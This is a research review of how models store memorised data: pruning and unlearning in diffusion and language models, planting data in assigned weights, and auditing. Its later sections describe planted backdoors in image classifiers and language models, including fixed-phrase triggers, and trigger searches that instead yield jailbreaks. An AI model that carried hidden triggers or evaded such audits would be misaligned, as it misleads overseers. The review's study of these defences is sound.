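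They first ran the search for one picture from 100 random starting points. Every search succeeded within 50 adjustments, and the final embeddings were more widely scattered than the starting points. This shows that the model has no single "address" for the picture, but the picture could still be stored in a small part of the model. A neuron with input weights (1, 0, 0) receives the same total input, 5, from the vectors (5, 0, 3) and (5, 9, 0), even though they are far apart. Many scattered embeddings could likewise activate the same few neurons.

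The second comparison was between activations in the layers that NeMo and Wanda prune. The 100 embeddings for one picture produced activations about as different from each other as those produced by the captions of 100 different memorised pictures, though slightly less different in Wanda's layers. This follows partly from the first result, because the values in cross-attention are the text embedding multiplied by a matrix, and scattered embeddings tend to give scattered values. The measure also adds up differences over a whole layer, so it could miss a few neurons that behaved the same way every time.

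In layers that work directly on the image, activations varied clearly more between captions for different pictures than between embeddings for the same picture, especially deeper in the network. Kowalczuk and colleagues expected this, because different pictures need different activations. The result also suggests that the network's processing of different embeddings for the same picture partly converges.

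Finally, they ran NeMo and Wanda on each of the 100 embeddings and compared the weights selected. For each pair of embeddings, they divided the number of weights selected for both by the number selected for either. With Wanda, this ratio was below 0.6 in most layers. With NeMo, it was above 0.8 in every layer except the first, where it was about 0.6, but they counted layers where NeMo found nothing as perfect agreement. NeMo found no neurons in three of the seven blocks, while Wanda found weights in all of them.

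An agreement near 0.6 still means that the selections share many weights, since two random selections of 1% of the weights would score only about 0.005. But agreement was about as high between captions for different pictures, so the methods find weights that recur across memorised pictures, as Chavhan and colleagues reported, and fail to find a set that belongs to one picture.

### Training the whole model to forget

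If no small set of weights holds a picture, removing it may require changes throughout the model. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning all the weights. They first used a pruned model to generate substitutes that resembled each memorised picture without copying it. They then searched for embeddings that made the model reproduce the original, and trained it to produce the substitutes instead. Training on ordinary images and captions at the same time preserved the model's other abilities.

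After five passes through the memorised pictures, the standard search of 50 adjustments recovered 2% of them. The measured distance from real images fell from 14.4 to 13.6, a slight improvement, though other quality tests showed some loss. After further training on 80,000 ordinary images, the search recovered 3%, so the pictures did not return the way supposedly deleted information sometimes does in language models.

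Even this fine-tuning may not remove the pictures completely. When Kowalczuk and colleagues started from random embeddings and allowed 100 adjustments, they recovered 29% of the pictures, well above the 8% for unmemorised pictures in the earlier control. The control started from captions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the fine-tuning left traces. Using longer searches during the fine-tuning reduced the 29% to 5%.

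They also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and it failed to remove the pictures even after 50 passes. They take this as more evidence that the pictures are spread over the whole model. But LoRA restricts how training can change each matrix, which could also explain the failure. The success of full fine-tuning doesn't show that the pictures were spread over the whole model either, since changing every weight would also overwrite pictures stored in a small part of it.

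### The route and the picture

The results of NeMo and DoRI are compatible if a few neurons link the caption to the picture, while the picture itself is stored elsewhere. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already suggested something like this, writing that the neurons they found trigger the copying, which other parts of the network then carry out. Switching those neurons off would stop the caption from producing the picture, but a slightly different embedding could still produce it by another route. The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B may work similarly, by giving access to facts that they do not contain.

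The small number of weights per neuron supports this reading. Each text vector has 768 entries, so a value neuron has 768 input weights, plus a few hundred output weights. These are far too few to specify most pictures made of 16,384 numbers, even combined with everything the model has learned about faces and lettering. A neuron that helps trigger several portraits also can't determine on its own which one appears.

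It is less clear where the pictures are stored. Hintersdorf and colleagues randomly switched off half the neurons in individual convolutional layers, and the model still reproduced memorised pictures, though often with lower quality. This could be because the pictures are stored redundantly across many layers, or because they are stored in a layer that was left intact. Kowalczuk and colleagues favour the view that the pictures are distributed throughout the model. Their strongest evidence is that they could still recover the pictures after repeatedly pruning the known routes to them, but they have not identified which weights hold any one picture.

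Blocking the route from caption to picture may be good enough for someone who runs the model on a private server and accepts only typed captions. Kowalczuk and colleagues used an existing method to search for new wordings that would bring the pictures back after pruning, and found none. The difference between blocking a picture and deleting it matters when the weights are public, or when a person has a legal right to have a picture deleted. Testing with only the original captions would suggest that Wanda had removed everything.

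### The age of the models

These findings come almost entirely from models released in 2022. Kowalczuk and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4 because it was the only model with a large public list of memorised captions. Kim and No found that some of the list's 500 captions reproduce an image only with particular seeds, and that others match a training image that isn't the intended one.

The developers of later models removed more duplicate images from their training data, which reduces memorisation. Hintersdorf and colleagues found no clear cases in Stable Diffusion v2, although Kowalczuk and colleagues later found 32 in v2.0. The way captions trigger memorised images may also have changed. According to Kim and No, v2.1 has a different text encoder that no longer pads captions with the end-of-text token, and exact copying largely disappears. They add that nobody has systematically examined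 memorisation in newer models such as Stable Diffusion v3 and FLUX. Those models may store fewer training images, but researchers can't repeat the pruning and recovery tests on them without a list of known cases.

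## Models trained to keep data in assigned weights

The pruning methods tried on Stable Diffusion search a trained model for the weights responsible for a picture. Engineers can avoid this search by deciding before training which weights will learn which data. Example-tied dropout did this for wrong labels in image classifiers, and researchers have since adapted the idea to language models. One team has also written invented personal data into known weights so that it can check whether unlearning methods change those weights.

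### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, an example can change almost every weight in the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restricted which weights each example can change. They run the network as usual, then block part of the gradient on its way back. For a neuron with activation $h$, they pass on

$$m\,h + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(h)$$

where $\text{stop}(h)$ has the same value as $h$ but sends no gradient back. The sum equals $h$ for any $m$, so the network's output stays the same. If $m = 1$, the neuron's input weights learn from the example, and if $m = 0$, they don't.

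To make a model forget a topic, they use three steps:

1. They add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. They train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the text to be forgotten, the original neurons in those layers learn more slowly than the new ones, or even in reverse.
3. They delete the new neurons and briefly train the model on other text to repair the damage.

They tested this on a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of children's stories, a fifth of which mention trees, forests or woodland. When all of those stories were labelled, leaving them out of training produced the forgetting that best survived retraining. When only some were labelled, routing removed more than leaving out the labelled ones did. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

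Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. Once the new neurons have learned something about forests from the labelled stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones. The original neurons then have less error to correct, so they learn less about forests. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream, and the output vectors for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" came to align with that coordinate too.

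The method worked less cleanly in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. After deleting those neurons, they trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text and then for 20 on two hazardous examples. Their figures for loss correspond to these changes in perplexity:

| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
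|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 5.4 times as high | 20% higher |
| Ordinary web text | 7.0 times as high | 3% higher |

Deleting the 640 neurons hurt performance on ordinary text more than on biology, so they were far from dedicated to virology. The difference that remained after retraining suggests that the deletion did remove some knowledge of virology.

### Keeping biology in a few neurons per layer

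Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter. Blocking the gradient at a neuron's activation still lets its output weights learn from the example, and it also distorts the gradients that reach earlier layers. Their version, selective gradient masking, calculates all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. It also trains the model to work without the dedicated weights, by switching them off for some of the ordinary text:

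| Training text | Dedicated weights during the run | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | On | Dedicated weights only |
| Labelled as ordinary | Off | All the others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the topic to remove. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They labelled a tenth of the text on other subjects as ordinary and left the rest unlabelled.

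The next table compares this model, with its dedicated weights removed, to models trained without certain articles. Each figure is the share of an ordinary model's computation needed to reach the same loss, so 100% means no change.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Leaving out biology articles | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
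| Leaving out related articles too | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on other subjects because they used the computation saved by filtering to train on those subjects. Gradient masking lowered the figure for those subjects by about 5%, but it kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the stricter filter did.

To test whether the knowledge of biology was really gone, Shilov and colleagues trained the models on biology again and counted the steps each needed to match an ordinary model. The gradient-masked model needed 350, as many as the strictly filtered model, which had seen hardly any biology, so the gradient-masked model probably had little knowledge left to recover. A model treated with RMU, the fine-tuning method that disrupts activations on unwanted text, needed only 50.

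However, the gradient-masked model was already poor at biology before the removal, scoring 15% on the scale in the table. Much of the biology had never entered the dedicated weights, perhaps because there were so few of them. A looser version, with 256 dedicated neurons per layer and some shared weights, scored 70% before removal and 12% afterwards. This version is better suited to giving vetted researchers the full model and everyone else the reduced one.

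Labelling mistakes did little harm in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. The researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. It is unknown whether the trend continues in models a thousand times larger.

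### Memorisation sinks

It may make sense to delete a whole topic, but a repeated passage usually contains useful language as well as the wording to be removed. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that this overlap makes memorized passages hard to remove from a model trained in the ordinary way. They trained a model on 20,000 stories and repeated another 100 stories 128 times each. They then used integrated gradients to choose which neurons to remove. This erased random strings of tokens with little damage, but worked much less well on natural stories.

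They also proved that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent does not give memorised examples their own separate features. It favours small weights, and reusing features that already serve general prediction takes smaller weights than building new ones. So a memorised passage that resembles the rest of the training text tends to share features with it.

Restricting the gradients didn't solve the problem in their experiments. When repeated stories could change only the memorisation neurons, the rest of the network couldn't learn about language from those stories. Removing the memorisation neurons also made the model worse on new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues call the cause co-adaptation. Suppose the memorisation neurons add 1 point to a correct word's score in every story, and the word needs 4 points. The general neurons then learn to supply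 only 3, so the model falls short when the memorisation neurons are removed. Co-adaptation may also explain why deleting the virology neurons hurt performance on ordinary text so much. Switching off the dedicated weights during part of training, as Shilov and colleagues do, should reduce it.

Memorisation sinks work much like example-tied dropout. In the small model, 70% of the MLP neurons were always on, and each story switched on a fixed 30% of the rest, chosen by its ID number. Training on other stories partly erases a story's exact wording from the shared neurons, but it changes that story's sink neurons less often, so the wording builds up there. Because different stories use different sinks, the shared neurons cannot come to depend on any particular set.

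With all the sinks removed, the small model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on web text. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between their loss on repeated stories and on new ones, and the models predicted new stories at least as well as models that had seen each story only once.

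The separation therefore sacrifices little but is incomplete, because some memorised wording stays in the shared neurons. Stories also share sinks. Each sink was active for about 30 of the 100 repeated stories in the small experiment and for about 6,000 of the others. The method also needs to recognise repeats. It still worked when 10% of repetitions had the wrong identification number, but worked much less well at 50%. Nobody has yet tested it against someone determined to extract the passages.

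### Experts and memory tables

Some model designs already divide their weights into parts that only certain inputs use. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. Ghosal and colleagues cite earlier findings that experts specialise mainly in low-level syntax and often duplicate one another, which suggests that they don't each collect their own facts.

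Assigning the experts by topic helps only if the labels are complete. Cloud and colleagues tested a model with one expert for the forest stories and another for everything else. When some forest stories had no label, the second expert learned from them, and removing the first expert no longer made the model forget. Because only one of the two experts was active for any story, absorption did not occur. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) similarly aims to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts.

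A memory layer makes the parts much smaller. It holds a large table of keys and values, of which each token uses only the few whose keys match best:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} s_i\, v_i$$

Here $T(x)$ is the short list of matching rows for input $x$, and $s_i$ is the weight given to row $i$. Other designs skip the matching and calculate the row number directly from the last few tokens. An MLP block has a similar form, but many of its neurons may be active at once.

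An engineer can record which rows the model reads for "the capital of Ireland" and blank them. Inputs that don't use those rows give exactly the same output as before, so the loss of general ability depends on how many other inputs use them. However, a fact may not have its own row in the table. Training usually decides what goes into a row, several facts can share one, and the model's attention and MLP blocks may have learned the same fact as well. In that case, the model could still answer "Dublin" after the rows are blanked.

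### Personal data in known weights

Chang and colleagues tested search methods on sentences they had written into chosen neurons. LACUNA, a testbed from July 2026, tests unlearning methods in a similar way. It continues the training of two language models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B, on profiles of invented people. It divides the people into six groups and gives each group its own mask, a random 5% of the model's weights, with no overlap between masks. Training on a group's data updates only the weights in that group's mask, while training on neutral text updates the whole model.

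They then taught the models to answer questions about the profiles, using small added weights in the last two layers, which the masks did not cover. With so few weights to store the data in, the models memorised fewer profiles than with unrestricted training. For each of four kinds of data (email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence), the developers chose 100 memorised profiles to forget and 100 to keep, always from different groups.

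After unlearning, LACUNA gives each weight a score, such as the size of its change or how far the change reversed what the weight had learned from the profiles. The localisation score is the area under a curve (AUC), which has a simple meaning:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{inside}} > s_{\text{outside}})$$

The AUC is the chance that a random weight inside the mask scores higher than a random weight outside it, with ties counted as half. Suppose two weights inside the mask change by 3 and 1, and two outside change by 2 and 0. The inside weight changes more in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A method that changes weights without regard to the mask gets 0.5. The developers tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported the most favourable one for each method.

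They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit rewrites chosen MLP layers, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to train, and SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely. For comparison, OracleGrad receives the true mask and may change only the weights inside it. Its simple objective raises the error on the data to forget and lowers it on the data to keep.

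These are the results for email addresses. The first two columns of figures give the share of tokens in the deleted addresses that the model still got right, and the last two give the change in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Still right, 1B | Still right, 7B | AUC, 1B | AUC, 7B | MMLU, 1B | MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 37.1% | 0.500 | 0.500 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
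| MemFlex | 36.8% | 1.6% | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 9.8% | 0.515 | 0.512 | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.915 | 0.911 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

SimNPO suppressed the data well. In the 1B model, the average probability of a deleted email address fell to 0.9%, and the model reproduced even less of the other kinds of data. But the changes SimNPO made were almost unrelated to where the data was stored. In the 7B model, SimNPO also heavily damaged general knowledge, while OracleGrad did not. AlphaEdit suppressed the data least, and it harmed the data to be kept nearly as much as the data to be deleted.

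### What came back

The developers next tried to make the deleted data resurface. They trained each model to answer questions about other invented people, then prompted it up to 200 times and counted how many of the 100 deleted profiles leaked at least once. For email addresses, the ranking was as follows:

| Method | Deleted profiles that leaked |
|---|---|
| AlphaEdit and MemFlex | A large share |
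| SimNPO | Some |
| OracleGrad | Fewest |

Before the extra training, the 7B model got right only 1.6% of the tokens that MemFlex had deleted, so anyone who tested its answers then would have wrongly concluded that the deletion had worked.

The 7B model generally leaked much less than the 1B model. The developers don't know whether larger models resist resurfacing or the simple attack was too weak at that size.

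The numerical data did not fit the pattern. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, although its localisation scores were close to 0.5. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model. Resisting this attack therefore did not require changing the right weights.

The advantage for email addresses also can't be attributed to location alone, because OracleGrad and SimNPO use different training objectives as well as different sets of weights. A cleaner comparison would run OracleGrad's objective once inside the true mask and once inside a random mask of the same size. If the model trained with the random mask leaked more, location would have to be the reason.

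LACUNA's attack also used questions in the same form as the original ones. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that training on text with a similar sentence structure restores supposedly forgotten information more effectively than training on text about a similar topic. The attack was therefore probably strong in this respect, but training on text with a different structure might recover different profiles.

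### Does it matter which weights change?

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning works because it changes the weights where a fact is stored, which they took to be the output weights of particular MLP neurons. They used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a tenth of TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, as the data to be forgotten. They concluded that no fixed set of weights has to change for a model to unlearn something, which undermines the usual reason for looking for such a set.

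This is compatible with LACUNA's results for email addresses, because there are many ways to stop a model from giving an answer. Suppose the weights in a mask add 10 points to the score of someone's email address. An unlearning method then lowers the score by 10, spreading the change evenly over all the weights. The mask holds 5% of the weights, so it still adds 9.5 points, and the other weights now subtract 9.5. The total is zero, just as it would be if the method had cleared the mask. The difference between the two cases appears only when further training weakens the subtraction and the model gives the address again.

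Hase and colleagues found much the same with edits, which worked even in layers where tracing had found little of the original fact. The location of a change may matter little for the model's output but still affect whether the change lasts. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) distinguishes reversible forgetting, in which the model's internal features mostly survive, from irreversible forgetting, in which they change substantially. The two look similar in tests of the model's output. Whether forgetting can be reversed depends partly on settings such as the learning rate, so even a method that changes the right weights may not change them enough.

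Editing the right stage of processing could help remove a fact when the exact weights that store it are unknown. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the MLP layers that look up the fact instead of the later parts that extract the answer. Editing only the later parts could leave the fact in the residual stream, where someone could find another way to extract it. Editing the lookup layers requires locating only a stage of the computation, but it would still miss a second path through other layers.

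### From random masks to ordinary models

LACUNA shows that existing methods miss a known target. It says less about whether they would miss the weights that an ordinary model uses, because a random mask is an unusually hard thing to find. The gradient for the weight between input $b$ and output $a$ of a layer is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ab}} = \sum_t \delta_a^{(t)}\, x_b^{(t)}$$

where $x_b^{(t)}$ is the input at token $t$ and $\delta_a^{(t)}$ is the error signal that reaches the output. Nothing in this formula depends directly on whether $W_{ab}$ belongs to the mask. Since the mask takes a random share of every row and column, weights inside and outside it should have gradients of about the same size. A method that follows the gradient would be expected to score close to 0.5.

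Methods that select whole neurons or layers have no better chance, because almost every neuron contains some weights from the mask. If a person's data were stored in just three neurons, the same methods might find them. LACUNA also tested masks made of complete neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised the data about equally well. The main experiments used scattered weights because these require no assumptions about the model's design. Repeating the unlearning tests with the other masks would be fairer to methods that select neurons.

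The weights in a LACUNA mask aren't dedicated to the profiles, either. They were part of a working language model before it was trained on the profiles, and they still contribute to everything else it does. OracleGrad therefore has to retrain them, whereas Shilov and colleagues could set their biology neurons to zero. Its success suggests that an engineer can remove data from shared weights without much damage if the location is known.

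An ordinary model may have no such location. Its associations may be spread over far more than 5% of the weights, with several ways of producing the same answer. LACUNA acknowledges that dense models (those without separate experts) may not store memories very locally, and suggests confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training.

That advice suits a subject like virology better than it suits individual people. An engineer can decide before training that virology should be removable, but usually can't know which person will later ask for their data to be deleted. Giving everyone a separate set of weights isn't practical at LACUNA's scale, where masks of 5% leave room for only 20 groups. If each group held thousands of people, deleting one person's data would again require separating it from other data in the same weights.

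## Auditing a model for a hidden or deleted association

Engineers who assign data to chosen weights know where to look for it, but an auditor usually has only the finished model. The auditor may want to know whether the model holds an undisclosed association, such as a secret phrase that changes its behaviour, or still holds one that the developer claims to have deleted.

If every association had its own neuron, an auditor could find a hidden association by checking which inputs activate each neuron and which outputs it makes more likely. At one second per neuron, an automated check of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take just over five days. To confirm a deletion, the auditor would only have to check the neuron that had stored that association.

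With distributed storage, an auditor can't identify an association by inspecting a single neuron. The auditor can instead question the model in many different ways, or train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect the association in the model's activations. The auditor can also train the model further and see whether a deleted association returns. All three methods require some idea of what to look for, because a probe needs labelled examples and a behavioural test needs the right question.

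### Triggers in image classifiers

Backdoors are a convenient test case. A backdoor is a hidden link from a trigger to an output that an attacker has chosen. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reproduced one in a face-recognition network. They added the same pair of sunglasses to training pictures of 180 people and labelled those pictures as one target person. The network then identified anyone wearing the sunglasses as the target. A test on ordinary faces would not have revealed this, because the network was 97.8% accurate on them.

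The sunglasses never appear in clean pictures, so a neuron that responds only to them stays inactive on those pictures, and removing it doesn't reduce accuracy on them. Liu and colleagues therefore ran each network on clean inputs, recorded the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, and pruned the neurons with the lowest averages first. They stopped when accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by more than 4%.

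| Network | Trigger | Attack success before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Sunglasses | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | A noise pattern | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | A sticky note | 98% | 35% |

The backdoor attacks kept working until pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer. Many of the pruned neurons responded to neither clean inputs nor the trigger, so a quiet neuron is not necessarily a backdoor neuron. An auditor also can't use the procedure to determine whether a network has a backdoor, because clean networks have quiet neurons too. The link from trigger to label can also be stored in neurons that clean inputs activate, in which case pruning the quiet neurons doesn't remove it. For this reason, Liu and colleagues recommended briefly retraining the pruned network on clean data.

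Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for neurons that are easy to wake up. They slightly rescaled each neuron's weights $w$ and bias $b$, which changes its output for an input $h$ to

$$f\big((1+\delta)\, w \cdot h + (1+\xi)\, b\big)$$

They chose the small numbers $\delta$ and $\xi$ that most increased the network's error on clean images. Suppose a backdoor neuron has $w \cdot h = 1$ and $b = -0.95$ on a clean image, so its output is only 0.05. Making the weights 20% larger and moving the bias 20% closer to zero raises the output to 0.44, almost nine times as much. Backdoored networks disturbed in this way made more errors than a clean network did, and in most of those errors they predicted the attacker's chosen label, although no image contained the trigger.

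An auditor could use this as a warning sign. It would suggest which label the attacker chose, but not what the trigger looks like. Wu and Wang used it for repair, by pruning neurons until the network stayed accurate under such disturbances. They tested the method on six backdoors in a ResNet-18 image classifier, using only 500 clean images. These are the averages:

| Repair | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
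|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| Retraining on clean images, at the higher of two learning rates | 87.0% | 3.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.0% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 92.5% | 1.2% |

Pruning can evidently remove a backdoor from a small classifier with little loss of performance. But methods that work on backdoors may not work on an association the network learned from a single example. In Schoepf and colleagues' tests, a method that was good at removing triggers failed on random wrong labels.

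### Triggers in language models

Recent work suggests that backdoors in language models use parts that already have other functions. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models with harmless backdoors planted during pretraining. A fixed phrase makes these models switch from English to another language. The researchers identified the ten attention heads most important for the trigger and the ten most important for the output language. Depending on the model, about three to six heads were on both lists. An auditor who looked only for heads that do nothing on ordinary text would miss these shared heads.

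Disabling parts of a language model can still weaken a backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that making one head's attention pattern uniform, in the layers most important for the backdoor, reduced attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that its pruning defence lowered the average attack success rate in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 56.53% to 7.33%. As with the mislabelled images, these results don't show that the head or the neurons served only the backdoor.

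The best pruning strategy may also depend on the trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of pruning attention heads without knowing the trigger. Choosing heads by their gradients worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, but two other strategies worked better when it was a writing style. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't tell which strategy to use.

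Finding the trigger is harder than weakening it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one. They instead produced jailbreaks, strings that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

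A much simpler method worked wherever the backdoor was effective. Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. However, their candidates included the real trigger. Testing each token alone takes about 3.6 million prompts, which is feasible, but testing every ordered pair would take about 86 billion, and the Gaperon triggers are three words long. Some of the 800 models had no trigger phrase and instead wrote negatively about a certain famous person whenever that person came up, so an auditor would have to think of asking about the right person.

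An auditor can detect some signs of tampering without finding the trigger. Many of the poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues consider this a useful warning that something is wrong with a model, though it doesn't identify the hidden association.

### Searching with sparse autoencoders

An auditor can read through a list of an SAE's features without first having to name the hidden content. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this is what SAEs are best for. They accept that SAEs often do worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows the concept. Across 113 classification tasks, for example, classifiers that used SAE features were no better than those that used the model's original activations. This is unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about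 a text than the activations it came from.

Unlike simple classifiers, an SAE can produce a list of concepts that nobody has thought of, and the researcher can then pick out the features that predict something of interest and check them separately. Because of this check, an unreliable feature does less harm than it would in a detector. Peng and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs applied to human preference data revealed that people often preferred toxic answers. They only propose using SAEs for auditing, and a hidden association is a difficult target for this approach. If the auditor chooses features by their activity on ordinary text, a feature for a secret trigger will never stand out. The SAE may not even have such a feature, because SAEs tend to miss rare content.

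Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested SAEs on the Gaperon backdoors, using triggers they already knew. They looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger phrase but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. To test whether the features controlled the backdoor, they strengthened a feature on prompts without the trigger and removed the chosen features on prompts with it. These are the best results for the French trigger at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, with two SAE designs. The figures in a row can come from different training runs.

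| SAE design | Triggered examples in the SAE's training data | F1 | French output after strengthening a feature | Fall in French output after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.02% | 0.946 | 95% | 38 points |
| JumpReLU | 1% | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| Matryoshka | 0.02% | 0.810 | 2% | 4 points |
| Matryoshka | 1% | 1.000 | 2% | 6 points |

The last row shows perfect detection and almost no control. Features of the attention and MLP outputs also often detected the trigger reliably, but changing them seldom affected the language. The features that controlled the language were in the residual stream. Detection may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a backdoor exists, but an engineer who removed a feature that only detects the trigger would probably leave the backdoor working.

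The results also show why an auditor can't rely on probes alone. Antoun and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the signal from the French trigger passed through the middle layers along directions that ordinary language probes missed. The final MLP block then turned it into a preference for French words.

Antoun and colleagues used their knowledge of the trigger at every stage of this work, to choose the prompts, rank the features and, in half of the rows above, enrich the SAE's training data. An auditor without it would have to notice one suspicious feature among many that are almost never active. Access to the training data would help, but finding a trigger there doesn't prove that the model learned it. For example, the training data of another model family, Apertus, contains 50 planted conversations, each repeated twice, meant to make the model answer in German, but in early tests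 Antoun and colleagues could not reliably get the released models to do so.

### Checking whether a deletion worked

An auditor checking a deletion at least knows what to look for. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched the weights directly for what they call concept vectors, each of which is the output weights of one MLP neuron. They scored every token by how strongly a neuron's output weights favour it. The top tokens for one neuron included "Harry", "Hog" and "wand", so it evidently promotes text about Harry Potter.

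Hong and colleagues searched the 352,256 MLP neurons in each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B:

1. In each layer, they ranked the neurons by their average score across the whole vocabulary and dropped 30% of them.
2. GPT-4 rated how clearly the top tokens of each remaining neuron expressed one concept. The researchers then reviewed the best candidates by hand, which left 130 in LLaMA and 245 in OLMo.
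3. They added random noise to each candidate's output weights. They kept the candidate only if the model's answers about its concept changed substantially and its answers about five other concepts stayed similar.

This left 105 vectors in LLaMA and 180 in OLMo. The researchers then applied existing unlearning methods to each concept and compared its vector before and after unlearning. They also tested Needle, a method that uses the vector's known location to damage it directly. In the table for LLaMA, token overlap is the number of top tokens that appear both before and after unlearning, divided by the number that appear at either time. The answer scores measure how closely the new answers match the original model's wording, with 1 meaning identical.

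| Method | Token overlap | Answers about the deleted concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO (training on preferred and rejected answers) | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT, trained to give an empty answer | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

An overlap of 0.988 means about 199 of the top 200 tokens stayed the same. Gradient difference, DPO and RMU changed what the model wrote but barely changed the vector. They also changed answers about other concepts almost as much, so part of their apparent success was general disruption. LACUNA reached a similar conclusion with planted personal data, finding that the methods it tested mostly changed weights that did not store the data.

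Damaging a single vector with Needle had a large and selective effect, but answers about the deleted concept still scored 0.532, so much of the knowledge must be elsewhere. Hong and colleagues accept this and treat changing the vector as a minimum requirement. An auditor who finds the vector intact has good reason to think that the deletion was incomplete, but a changed vector is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to remove more of a concept by splitting MLP vectors into features and erasing the relevant ones from the weights, and reports accuracy on the target concept as low as 7.7%.

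Hong and colleagues also asked whether an intact vector helps people recover deleted knowledge. For ten concepts with particularly distinct vectors, they measured the vectors' activations on ordinary questions and on questions with a jailbreak added. On ordinary questions, the average activation was 2.50 in the original model and 1.42 after unlearning with DPO. The strongest jailbreak raised the unlearned model's activation to 2.92, above the original model's level on ordinary questions. The same jailbreak raised the original model's activation by about as much, to 4.02, so the rise is not specific to unlearning. When they damaged the vectors instead, hand-written jailbreaks recovered very little from LLaMA, and its answers about other concepts stayed mostly intact.

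These concepts were favourable cases because the researchers kept only vectors that a person could interpret and that had a selective effect when damaged. The benchmark therefore can't show how many concepts have such a vector. The concepts were also common, such as Harry Potter and *Star Wars*. Hong and colleagues warn that a model may store rarer knowledge in a less obvious form, and a private person's address is likely to be rare.

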